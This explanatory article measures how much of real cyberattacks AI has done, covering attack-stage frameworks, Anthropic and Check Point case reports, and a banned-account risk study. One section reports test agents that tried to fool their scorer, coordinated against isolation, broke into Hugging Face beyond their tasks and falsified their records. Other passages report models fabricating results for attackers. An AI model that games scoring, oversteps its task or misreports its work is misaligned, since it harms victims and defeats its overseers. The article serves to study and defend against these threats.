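# How much of a cyberattack AI can carry out, and how attacker capacity is measured

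## What are the steps of a cyberattack, and what counts as automating one?

A cyberattack is a deliberate attempt to get into a computer system without permission, or to put it out of action, usually to steal, spy, disrupt or extort money. Attackers have always used software. In the 2020s they also gained large language models, which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text. These models can answer questions, write computer code and, once a developer connects them to other tools, carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Criminal groups and state hackers now use them, while AI companies and government institutes test how much of an attack they can carry out. Defenders care about the results because attacks take up skilled people's time, and saving that time may let the same people attack more often.

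How much of an attack AI can do depends partly on how the attack is divided. Security staff mostly use two schemes: a short sequence of stages and a long list of methods.

### The attack chain

*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), a paper from the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, applies the military idea of a "kill chain" to computer intrusions and splits them into seven stages. An ordinary ransomware attack on, say, a regional building supplier, in which criminals lock the company's files and demand money to unlock them, passes through all seven.

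In *reconnaissance*, the first step, the group looks for companies that could pay, chooses the supplier, and finds out who works in its accounts office and what software it runs. In *weaponization*, the group prepares a file that combines a way of getting code to run with a program for controlling the machine afterwards. In *delivery*, it sends the file, here in an email with a false invoice. In *exploitation*, the code runs because of a flaw in the software or because an employee opened the file.

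*Installation* then gives the intruders lasting access to the accounts computer. In *command and control*, that computer connects to the group's server, through which a person can send it instructions. The group can then begin the last stage, *actions on objectives*. It spreads to other computers in the same network (security staff call this lateral movement), copies out customer records, encrypts the files and leaves a ransom note.

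Hutchins and colleagues stressed that the stages form a chain, so blocking any one of them stops the attack, and defenders have seven chances to do so. For the same reason, an AI system that manages six stages but fails at the seventh earns no ransom unless a person completes the missing stage.

In *Automating Cyber Attacks*, a Georgetown University study, Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues (2020) use the chain but warn that it makes attacks look too linear, since attackers skip some steps and merge others. Their own version has six steps and treats spreading through a network as a separate step, while Lockheed Martin's version includes it in the last of seven stages. An AI system that handles the spreading therefore does one of the six steps in their version, but only part of one stage in Lockheed Martin's.

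### MITRE ATT&CK

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers have done in real incidents. It classifies their actions by tactic, the attacker's goal at a given moment, and by technique, a way of reaching that goal. For example, "Initial Access" is a tactic, and emailing a harmful attachment is one technique for achieving it. In the building supplier's case, the spread between computers falls under the tactic Lateral Movement, the copying of records under Exfiltration, and the encryption under Impact.

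The Enterprise part of the catalogue, which covers company networks, had 14 tactics through version 18, and researchers usually still give that number. MITRE's *Updates* for April 2026 show that version 19 split one tactic, Defense Evasion, into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Version 20 has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* for October 2026. In studies that mapped their data to an older version, the figures for Defense Evasion therefore have no single counterpart in the new scheme.

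The techniques are spread unevenly. An older version listed by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense has 44 techniques under Defense Evasion and 9 under Lateral Movement. A model could therefore cover many techniques and still not help an attacker move from the accounts computer to the rest of the supplier's network.

### Three degrees of AI involvement

A technique has the same entry in the catalogue whether a person or a machine carried it out, so describing automation requires a further distinction. AI can *advise*, as when the operator (the person or group running the attack) asks a model to explain an unfamiliar type of server and then does all the work. AI can *execute a step it is given*, as when the operator hands over a hundred thousand copied documents, asks for the contracts and bank details, and gets a list back. Or AI can *choose and link steps itself*, as when the operator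 names a company and a goal, and the model decides what to examine, acts on what it finds and moves on to the next step. The model needs a scaffold to do this, which is the software around it that lets it use tools and work through a long task.

Published scales have more levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) collects several. In one, the levels are named for the AI's role, such as tool, consultant, collaborator or expert. In another, they are named for the user's role, and at the fifth level the user only observes while the AI makes all the decisions. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) adapts the car industry's self-driving levels to security work, with six levels from no tools to full autonomy. *CAI Fluency* (2025) uses the same six and reserves the name "partial automation" for level 2, where AI does specific tasks and a person validates the results and approves actions. More broadly, the phrase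 means that AI carries out some steps while a person does, directs or approves the rest. This wider sense is more useful for describing attacks, and it includes a model that picks its own steps, as long as a person has to approve a few of them.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that, at the start of 2026, people usually still set the strategy in cyberattacks that used AI, broke operations into manageable pieces and stepped in when the AI made mistakes, while AI took on technical subtasks such as writing code or identifying targets.

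The number of techniques an attacker uses AI for is a poor guide to how much of the attack is automated. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that the AI company Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. One espionage group received the highest possible score on Anthropic's own risk scale, yet it had used AI for only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk users. The group differed in how it linked techniques together. It had built a system in which the model ran the steps and selected the next one, whereas most users wanted help making tools. ATT&CK had no entries for that kind of linking when Guru and colleagues wrote in June 2026, and the October version added some AI-enabled techniques.

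### Automation before language models

Attackers automated parts of their work decades before AI-assisted attacks. Buchanan and colleagues begin their history in 1986, when an intruder in Hanover spent months getting into American research computers by trying common account names and passwords by hand. Two years later the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disabled more than 2,000 computers in 15 hours without human direction. Free scanners, which probe a network and list the machines and software on it, date from the late 1990s. In 2017 the NotPetya worm spread and encrypted computers by itself, causing billions of dollars of damage. Once released, such a worm needs no operator, which is more automation than Bengio and colleagues found in the AI-assisted attacks they surveyed.

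Older tools could not deal with situations their makers had not foreseen. The Conficker worm infected millions of machines in 2008 and instructed them all to contact the same website on the same day. The traffic took the site down, and the worm's makers hardly used it afterwards. People still had to do the steps that required reading and judgement. When Chinese hackers got into networks that held plans for the C-17, an American military cargo plane, they could not tell which files mattered, so they sent lists of thousands of files to an aviation expert in Canada, who marked the ones worth copying.

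Language models can do that kind of reading. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) lists finding sensitive documents in large data stores among the uses of AI that real attackers had tried. According to *Cybersecurity AI*, an AI agent, unlike a scanner, can reason about its approach and change its strategy with little instruction. More steps of an attack can also be automated than before. In 2020, Buchanan and colleagues wrote that exploiting a previously unknown software flaw was largely human work. By June 2026, Guru and colleagues were describing an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, that found and exploited flaws at a level approaching the best human researchers.

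The older tools also cost less to run. Most of them needed little computing power, whereas the strongest AI needs a great deal, according to *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security. Each additional target adds to the cost of using an AI agent, while a worm's creator pays almost nothing for another victim.

### Capability uplift and throughput uplift

Buchanan and colleagues describe two attacks on Ukraine's power grid that show what automating a step can do for an attacker. In 2015 Russian hackers caused a blackout by taking over the grid's control computers and opening the circuit breakers manually, which required one operator for each substation. In 2016 they used code that could find the breakers and switch them by itself. In principle, this let them cause more blackouts with fewer people.

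Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift from throughput uplift. Capability uplift means that AI lets attackers do something they could not do before, as when a person who cannot program produces working ransomware. Throughput uplift means that AI lets them do more of what they could already do, or do it faster, as when an experienced group goes from one victim a month to three. In 2025 the DeepMind team judged that the models available then mainly helped attackers work faster and at larger scale.

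The line between speeding up an attacker and giving it a new ability is less firm than the definitions suggest. Finding an unknown flaw can take an expert months, which a small criminal group might manage in theory but be unable to afford. If AI cuts the work to a day, the group has gained only speed if "could already do" means with unlimited time, but it has gained a new ability if the phrase means with the money and staff the group actually has. A claim of capability uplift therefore means little unless readers know what resources the attacker started with.

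Both kinds of uplift are measured against the same attacker working without AI. The percentage of the work done by AI doesn't measure uplift because it leaves out that comparison. If a model does eight steps that a free scanner and a few old scripts would have done equally well, it does a large share of the attack but provides almost no uplift.

### What a percentage of an attack refers to

A statement such as "AI did 80 percent of the attack" can refer to the share of the attack's steps that AI carried out, the share of human effort it replaced, the share of attackers who used it, or the share of incidents in which it appeared. These shares can differ widely, as an invented example shows.

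Suppose that an attack has ten steps and that a group doing everything by hand spends 40 working hours on it. Two of the steps are hard and take 20 of those hours between them. The group gives the other eight steps to AI. AI now does 80 percent of the steps but only 50 percent of the effort. Each attack still takes the group 20 hours, so it can at best run twice as many attacks, and only if nobody has to check the AI's work. Somebody who mistook the 80 percent for a share of effort would expect each attack to take 8 hours and would predict five times as many attacks.

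Suppose 20 groups use AI in some way, and 6 of them hand over as many steps to it as this one does. Suppose also that investigators find signs of AI in 50 incidents, and that AI did most of the steps in 5 of them.

| Total | Count in the invented example | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the attack | 8 of 10 steps done by AI | 80% |
| Human effort | 20 of 40 working hours taken over by AI | 50% |
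| Attackers who use AI | 6 of 20 groups hand over eight steps | 30% |
| Incidents in which AI appears | 5 of 50 incidents with AI doing most steps | 10% |

If there were 500 incidents altogether, with and without AI, the last figure would fall to 1 percent.

Published percentages also depend on which total is used. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) credited AI with 80 to 90 percent of "tactical work", which Bengio and colleagues restated as a share of "the effort". Anthropic's own text encourages that reading, because it puts the human part at 10 to 20 percent of total effort. In the data of Guru and colleagues, 54 of the 832 accounts (6.5 percent) used AI for lateral movement, but lateral movement makes up only 0.7 percent of the 13,873 separate actions they recorded. Both numbers are correct, so a writer could make the practice look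 common or rare by choosing between them.

Which attacks go into the total also depends on who is counting. An AI company sees the accounts on its own service, all of which use AI, and often cannot tell what happened to the victims. Investigators called in by a victim can see the damage, but they may find no trace of a model that advised the attacker.

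## How much of the work has AI done in real attacks?

The first detailed public accounts of attacks run largely through AI date from the summer of 2025. Most come mainly from the company whose model the attacker used, and only one includes a percentage for the AI's share of the work. For the others, readers have to judge that share from the tasks the model did, the decisions people made themselves, and the records investigators had.

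### An extortion campaign run by one person

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, a programming agent built on Anthropic's model Claude, to steal data and extort money. The campaign may have hit at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data rather than encrypting anything. The demands started at $75,000 and occasionally exceeded $500,000.

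Claude worked on every stage. It searched thousands of internet-facing systems for weak ones, collected passwords during live break-ins, wrote malware and sorted the stolen records. It also analysed victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and it wrote the ransom notes. The criminal supplied the goals and a file of standing instructions with preferred methods. Anthropic found that, within those instructions, the model still made tactical and strategic decisions, such as which data to take.

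Anthropic gave no figure for the model's share of the work, and the sample documents it printed are simulations. Jacob Klein, who heads the company's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", a remark that OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* repeats. But three months later Anthropic wrote that in this campaign "humans remained very much in the loop". Both can be accurate if Klein meant that the model took part in every stage and Anthropic meant that a person kept steering it.

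### GTG-1002 and the figure of 80 to 90 percent

The later text is Anthropic's November 2025 report on a group it calls GTG-1002. The company noticed the group's activity in mid-September and spent ten days mapping it and banning accounts. It judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions.

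The group built a framework around Claude Code that divided an attack into small technical tasks, gave them to several copies of the model and tracked progress. The framework mostly used ordinary open-source security programs. Anthropic described the division of labour in each phase and gave an example with working times for two of the phases.

| Phase | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
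| Choosing targets | Almost nothing | Picked the organisations and started the framework |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Gave general direction |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Found a flaw, wrote code to exploit it and tested the code (1 to 4 hours) | Reviewed the findings and approved the break-in (2 to 10 minutes) |
| Stolen passwords and lateral movement | Collected passwords and tested where they worked | Reviewed the passwords and approved access to sensitive systems |
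| Data collection | Extracted a database and sorted it by intelligence value (2 to 6 hours) | Approved what to copy out (5 to 20 minutes) |
| Documentation | Wrote all the records | Apparently passed the access on to other teams |

People therefore intervened mainly where the operation was about to become riskier or more visible. In its shorter public summary, Anthropic estimated that people intervened at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" in each campaign. It called the operation the first documented large-scale cyberattack that ran without substantial human intervention.

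Anthropic inferred the figure of 80 to 90 percent from the pace of the activity, the number of requests and their pattern over time. At the peak, the framework made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no person could have typed. The model also took in far more data than it wrote. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model was analysing stolen files itself, since a model explaining things to a human reader would have produced more text.

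The high request rate is good evidence that nobody was typing the individual commands. It is much weaker evidence for a particular AI share of the work, because it fits 70 percent or 95 percent about equally well. Anthropic did not publish a count of steps or a formula. The full report gives AI's share of "tactical work", but Anthropic's summary gives it as a share of "the campaign", which would include choosing the targets and building the framework, both of which people did.

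The working times in the table do not reproduce the figure either. If the short times are paired with each other and the long times with each other, people account for 3 to 4 percent of the combined time in the break-in example and 4 to 5 percent in the database example, well below the 10 to 20 percent that Anthropic estimated. The difference may come from planning, building the framework or checking results, but Anthropic did not say. The model's hours also do not show how long a person would have needed for the same tasks, so they cannot be converted into hours of labour saved. Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude, so both sides of the estimate leave out any work the group did in other tools.

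Anthropic also found that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". For example, it reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed to have achieved, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. These errors also affect the percentage, because a measure based on request volume counts a useless request the same as a useful one. The model's share of the activity was therefore probably higher than its share of the results.

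### What outside researchers objected to

Security researchers questioned the account within days, and some did not believe the model could have done so well. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group asked why models gave these attackers what they wanted 90 percent of the time while everyone else got "ass-kissing, stonewalling, and acid trips". According to the article, legitimate security testers and programmers were reporting only modest gains from the same tools.

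Others accepted the account but thought it mattered less than Anthropic suggested. Ars Technica noted that only a few of about 30 attacks had succeeded, and asked whether the group would have done better with more human involvement. Many researchers compared the AI to Metasploit, a toolkit that hackers have used for decades without becoming much more dangerous. The independent researcher Kevin Beaumont said the attackers "aren't inventing something new here".

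These objections concern the uplift the group got from AI. They don't change the share of the work that AI did, since a model can do most of the work in an attack that fails. The low success rate is also hard to interpret because nobody has published a comparison with how often a human team would have got into the same 30 organisations.

The complaint about evidence is more serious. Anthropic released no indicators of compromise (IoCs), which are technical traces, such as server addresses, that let other security teams look for the same intruder in their own networks. Without them, outsiders could not confirm that the intrusions had happened, let alone check how many of the steps AI had carried out. A BleepingComputer article preserved in the AI Incident Database quotes Beaumont on the "complete lack of IoCs" and the security researcher Daniel Card, who called the report "marketing guff".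 A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called it "90% Flex 10% Value". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told an alarmed US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies subject to them, were manipulating him.

The day after publication, Anthropic corrected an error in its summary, changing "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". The corrected rate is still faster than a person could type, but the original overstated it by a factor of hundreds or more, and request speed was one of the main grounds for the 80 to 90 percent figure. Anthropic's next large collection of cases, in September 2026, did include indicators of compromise for several groups, but the percentage for GTG-1002 remains the company's own estimate.

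### The position in February 2026

In the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues used GTG-1002 as their main example of semi-autonomous hacking. They wrote that AI systems were automating more parts of attacks, but that nobody had reported an AI system conducting a real-world attack end to end. They used "end to end" to mean without people, which is stricter than what Klein meant by the phrase.

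They blamed unreliability over long sequences of steps. In research, AI agents issued irrelevant commands, lost track of how far the operation had got, and failed to recover from simple errors without human help. Anthropic reported a different problem in a live operation, which was false results. GTG-1002's framework may explain part of the difference. It stored the state of each attack outside the model, so the operators could resume after several days without reconstructing what had happened. Attackers can thus make up for some of a model's weaknesses with ordinary software, and part of the work credited to AI in such a case is the work of the people who wrote that software.

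### Criminal cases with a recovered record

A single operator broke into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026). Gambit Security, an Israeli firm, investigated the intrusions. Researchers recovered material from servers the attacker had controlled, including a log of the AI sessions. Unlike GTG-1002, this case therefore has a record that did not come from the company that made the model.

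The log covers 34 sessions, with 1,088 prompts from the attacker and 5,317 commands that AI carried out. Claude Code helped the operator find ways in, write the code to use them and move through the networks. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, analysed the data that came back, and new Claude sessions were given tasks based on its findings. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* reports that Claude resisted at first, warning the user about malicious intent, but later complied. Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts.

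These counts describe the human role more precisely than any percentage. The operator wrote about one prompt for every five commands, and about 32 prompts per session, although Check Point described such intrusions as running "with minimal human direction between steps". Some of those prompts may have only told the AI to continue, but the operator was at the keyboard throughout. By Anthropic's account, GTG-1002's operators made four to six decisions in a whole campaign. Check Point did not report how many commands the operator ran without AI, so nobody can calculate AI's share of all commands.

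The damage from the attack is less certain than the commands used in it. SC Media reported Gambit's finding that the thief took nearly 195 million taxpayer records, along with voter lists and civil registry files. Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute both dismissed the reported breach.

Another case in the same digest shows why saying that an attack "used AI" can be misleading. Researchers found an exposed server belonging to the operator of Bissa Scanner, a platform that had scanned millions of websites and broken into more than 900 systems. Conventional software did the scanning and breaking in. The operator used Claude Code to read and repair the scanner's code, improve the collection of stolen data and decide which victims to focus on. AI's share of the intrusion steps was small or nil, although it may have saved the operator a lot of programming time.

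In its annual *AI Security Report 2026*, published in July, Check Point Research summed up the year as AI having "crossed from assistant to operator". The Mexican breach and Chinese-linked espionage support that description, but other cases in the report concern preparation. One developer used an AI programming tool to write VoidLink, a system of about 88,000 lines of code for controlling infected computers, in under a week. Check Point's researchers at first thought a team had spent several months on it, and they note that AI's part in such software often can't be seen in the finished product. According to Defense One's *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack*, members of the ransomware group The Gentlemen used AI to build an internal management platform in three days. The same article reports that a Check Point executive told another outlet, Nextgov/FCW, that all this did not yet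 amount to fully autonomous hacking.

Gambit later studied three more attackers. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* reports that one of them, a suspected ransomware operator, used Claude Code during intrusions into six organisations in late June 2026, including an Australian energy utility. SOC Prime's *AI Across the Cyber Intrusion Lifecycle* (2026) adds a kind of failure that neither Anthropic nor Bengio and colleagues had listed. Automated changes to settings caused accidental network outages, a problem for intruders who want to stay hidden.

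In the second quarter of 2026, Google's threat analysts identified a criminal group with working code to exploit a previously unknown software flaw, and believed that AI had helped develop the code. Larsen, in *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*, calls this the first such case the analysts had seen from a criminal group. It also somewhat weakens Beaumont's point that attackers were inventing nothing new.

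### Anthropic's cases of 2026

The broadest set of recent cases again comes from Anthropic, whose *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, AI carried out or coordinated parts of the operation itself. This time Anthropic placed the cases along a range instead of giving percentages.

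In the attacks where AI did the least, people used Claude in conversation to help build malware or phishing sites. A Russian espionage group went further and had the model run commands inside victims' networks and collect passwords, while a person made each targeting decision. The group also left some tasks entirely to AI. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents altered it until it was no longer detected, and scheduled jobs renewed stolen access without human involvement.

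In the most autonomous attacks, agents worked for hours or days with little supervision. A criminal linked to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The intruder also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. Anthropic wrote that AI agents "performed nearly all of the work", a larger share than it claimed for GTG-1002, and published even less about how it reached that conclusion. In a separate campaign, one French-speaking activist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations and got into at least 14. By comparison, GTG-1002, which had state backing, got into a handful of its 30 targets.

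Even in the most automated cases, people chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. The February 2026 finding therefore still held for criminals and spies, if an end-to-end attack means one with no human involvement. Anthropic also warned against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step.

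### A break-in with no human attacker

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased internal one, on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a given software flaw. According to a passage quoted in Vectra AI's *Five AI attacks the same three blind spots*, OpenAI had switched off its usual safety filters for the test, and "no human directed the individual steps".

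OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour, two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that mistakes in the test had made many of the agents' tasks impossible, and that these agents began looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and they went ahead even though they recognised that the attack was outside their tasks.

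The agents also did the organising that people had done in every earlier case. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed on parts of the work. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that originated with this one.

AI carried out every step of this attack. Humans set the test, weakened the safeguards and supplied the computers. The attack is the clearest exception to the statement that AI had never carried out a real attack from start to finish. It is weaker evidence of what a criminal could have done at the time, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and one of the models was not available to the public. The agents were also pursuing a test score, so they did not have to pick a profitable victim or collect a ransom.

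The evidence is unusually rich but has gaps. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, and they call it "often-unreliable". In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents had falsified small parts of their own record. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text. They say that, apart from redactions they marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. A later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems was outside the scope of their investigation.

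Some of Anthropic's tests also got out of hand, as OpenAI's had. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* describes four incidents in Anthropic's hacking evaluations. Anthropic first called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend. It later withdrew that explanation and blamed biased reasoning and recklessness.

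### What the cases cannot show

Check Point Research found that every operation in its spring digest came to light through an attacker's mistake or an AI provider's monitoring, and none through the victim's own defences. An AI's commands resemble a skilled person's so closely that a victim can seldom tell from its logs which of the two issued them. The known cases therefore overrepresent careless attackers and those who use commercial models. A careful group running a model on its own computers could be giving AI more of the work than any group described here, and no provider would see it.

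Providers choose which of the cases they see to publish. Anthropic says that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones, so an average over them would overstate how much AI does for an ordinary attacker who uses Claude. The companies also have commercial interests. Anthropic recommends its models for defence in the same documents in which it describes their misuse, and Check Point sells protection against the attacks it reports. For these reasons, counts that outsiders have recovered deserve more weight than estimates that only the company can check, though the Mexican log suggests that the companies' general picture is right.

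A collection of AI cases also cannot show how common such attacks are, or how the same people would have done without a model. Such collections lag behind the technology too. All the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, apart from one case in which somebody was copying a model's abilities rather than hacking. The company found no malicious hacking with its stronger Fable and Mythos models, so the cases do not show how much of an attack criminals could hand over to those models.

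## Which steps do attackers give to AI?

The best-known AI-assisted attacks are unusual, which is partly why companies publish reports on them. To learn what attackers ordinarily want from AI, researchers need to classify the activity of many users by the same method. The most detailed public data of this kind come from Guru and colleagues, who studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of the users wanted help writing malware or hiding it. Few used AI to move through a network after breaking in, although some kinds of work inside networks became more common over the year.

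### How Anthropic chose and classified the accounts

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. It banned more than 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity that year, and Guru and colleagues kept only those with enough detail to classify. They summarised each account's activity and matched the techniques in the summary to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques and sub-techniques. About 99 percent of the observations belong to ATT&CK's Enterprise part and the rest to its part for mobile phones.

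Each observation probably records that an account used AI for a technique, however often the user asked for it, since there are 16.7 observations per account and the median account used AI for 16 techniques. In that case, a user who wanted one phishing email and a user who wanted ten thousand would each add one observation. The data therefore show how many attackers used AI for a step, but not how much of the step AI did.

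### How the risk score works

Guru and colleagues also scored each account from 0 to 100 on the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), which is the sum of three parts.

| Part | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | How clear the user's intent was, how skilled the user seemed, signs from threat intelligence, and efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could help with the harm, and which interface the user had |
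| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or possible consequences, in the judgement of investigators and automatic classifiers |

"Vulnerability" here means the help available from the model, not the usual weakness in the victim's system. Claude Code and direct connections for other software score higher than the chat window because they can automate actions. Claude graded the users' skill from their prompts and use of tools.

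Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack is unlikely to succeed if one of them is missing. Guru and colleagues added them instead, because they wanted to find cases that deserved attention even when one part was absent or unclear. Their two examples are a beginner who, while experimenting with a programming agent, accidentally produces a working exploit that can spread by itself, and a criminal who builds working malware that has no known victim.

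In an invented example, the beginner scores 0 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 20 for impact, and the criminal scores 30, 25 and 0. Multiplying the numbers gives each person a score of zero, so a company that relied on this method would ignore both. Adding them gives 50 and 55, so the company would review both, but two very different people end up with nearly the same score. ARiES sorts cases for review, and Guru and colleagues say it does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

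Because an AI model graded the users' skill, the researchers checked how much those grades affected the ranking. When they left the grades out of the score, the top six accounts stayed in the same order, and the ranking of all 832 barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order). Skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28).

### Mostly preparation and hiding

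The accounts used AI far more for preparing and concealing attacks than for working inside a victim's network.

| What the user wanted from AI | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Evasion of any kind | 84.4% |
| Malware development | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting files from a computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening security software | 54.9% |
| Gaining wider rights on a computer, or causing damage | 22.5% |
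| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

The rows overlap because most accounts used AI for many techniques. They also differ in breadth, since evasion and lateral movement are whole tactics and malware development is a single entry in the catalogue.

Evasion leads partly because the category was so broad. Guru and colleagues counted 64 evasion techniques in the Enterprise and Mobile catalogues together, and the accounts they studied used 32 of them. A tactic with so many techniques will include more accounts. But disguising files is just one technique, and ten times as many accounts used AI for it as for all of lateral movement. It is also easier to place than evasion as a whole in the current catalogue, which splits evasion between tactics. Rees's listing in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* puts disguising files under the new tactic Stealth, and disabling security tools under Defense Impairment.

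Attackers can collect files only after breaking in, but the program that collects them may be one that AI wrote weeks earlier. An ATT&CK entry describes what an action achieves, so a user who asks for a program to search infected computers for documents could be counted under collection while still preparing the attack. Some of the 55.9 percent is probably work of this kind.

The 6.5 percent for lateral movement is a share of all 832 accounts, and many of their users may never have got into a network. The 54 who used AI for this step would be 90 percent of the intruders if 60 users had got in, but only 9 percent if 600 had. Guru and colleagues also found little use of AI for attacks on cloud systems or on the directory services that manage a company's user accounts, although both are common in real intrusions. Either few of these users got that far, or they used older tools for those steps.

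Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* used 11 months of the same data. The median attacker used AI for 15 techniques, while the accounts in Anthropic's full study used it for hundreds between them. Verizon's web page for the report presents the median as if it were the total, stating that generative AI now helps with 15 different attack techniques, and TechTarget likewise reported that attackers used AI "across 15 ATT&CK techniques".

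TechTarget also reported that fewer than 2.5 percent of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques. This fits the view that AI mainly lets attackers do familiar things faster. But it is weak evidence that attackers invented nothing, because the researchers classified every action using a catalogue of methods already seen in real attacks.

### The shift between the two half-years

The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months of the study to 56.1 percent in the second six months. Guru and colleagues attribute part of this rise to users who wanted help during live operations, including people with low and moderate skill.

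The techniques changed in the same direction, but by less. Use of AI for account discovery (finding which user accounts exist in a system) rose by 8.9 percent, and use for automatically copying data out rose by 6.2 percent. Use for developing malware and other tools fell by 12 percent, and use for phishing fell by 8.6 percent. The median account still used AI for 16 techniques, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. The late stages of an attack still made up a small part of the observations.

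When a typical account scores a few points below "medium", a modest change in behaviour can move a large share of accounts into that category. So the jump from 33.5 to 56.1 percent does not mean that attackers became 1.7 times as dangerous.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) concludes that AI can now perform work inside networks for people who lack the skill to do it themselves. The least skilled users in the data used AI for about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled for about 20, so skill made little difference to the range of help they sought. The study shows that less skilled people tried these steps with a model's help, but it has no record of what the same people could do without AI, so it provides only part of the case for capability uplift.

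Lateral movement was the strongest sign of a high-risk account. The 54 users who had AI help with it scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all users. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, since investigators and classifiers give points for possible harm, and an intruder who spreads through a network can do a lot of harm.

### Why counting techniques missed the most dangerous group

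The number of techniques an account used was only weakly correlated with its risk score (0.27 across the whole dataset). GTG-1002, which received the maximum score, used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. That is more than the median of 16 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used a similar range and several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

According to Guru and colleagues, GTG-1002 stood out for how it linked its techniques together. Suppose two users both use AI to find servers, list user accounts, collect passwords, log in to other computers and package files. The first asks five separate questions over a month and does the work personally. The second builds software that gives the model the result of each step and lets it choose the next one. A list of techniques would look the same for both, but only the second user can attack several victims overnight. GTG-1002 worked like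 the second user, and its model also adapted to equipment that nobody had prepared it for.

This explanation is convincing for GTG-1002, but it rests on one case. ARiES has no separate part for linking, and Guru and colleagues did not report how many of the other accounts did it. A state-backed group with clear intent and confirmed victims might have scored close to 100 even if people had chosen every step. The case shows that a count of techniques can miss a very dangerous attacker, but not how much linking adds to the danger in general.

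All 13,873 observations fitted version 18 of ATT&CK, but they did not include the linking that Guru and colleagues considered most important, because the catalogue had no entry for it. The researchers proposed new categories that cut across the existing tactics, and Anthropic began discussing changes with MITRE.

MITRE has added several AI entries since version 18. SCYTHE, a security company, lists "Query Public AI Services" and "Generate Content" among the additions in version 19. Rees's list for version 20 includes two kinds of prompt injection, in which an attacker gives an AI system harmful instructions. Each of these entries describes a single act, and prompt injection is an attack on an AI system rather than by one. MITRE has also given GTG-1002's campaign its own entry, whose text describes how the operators divided the attack into tasks for AI agents.

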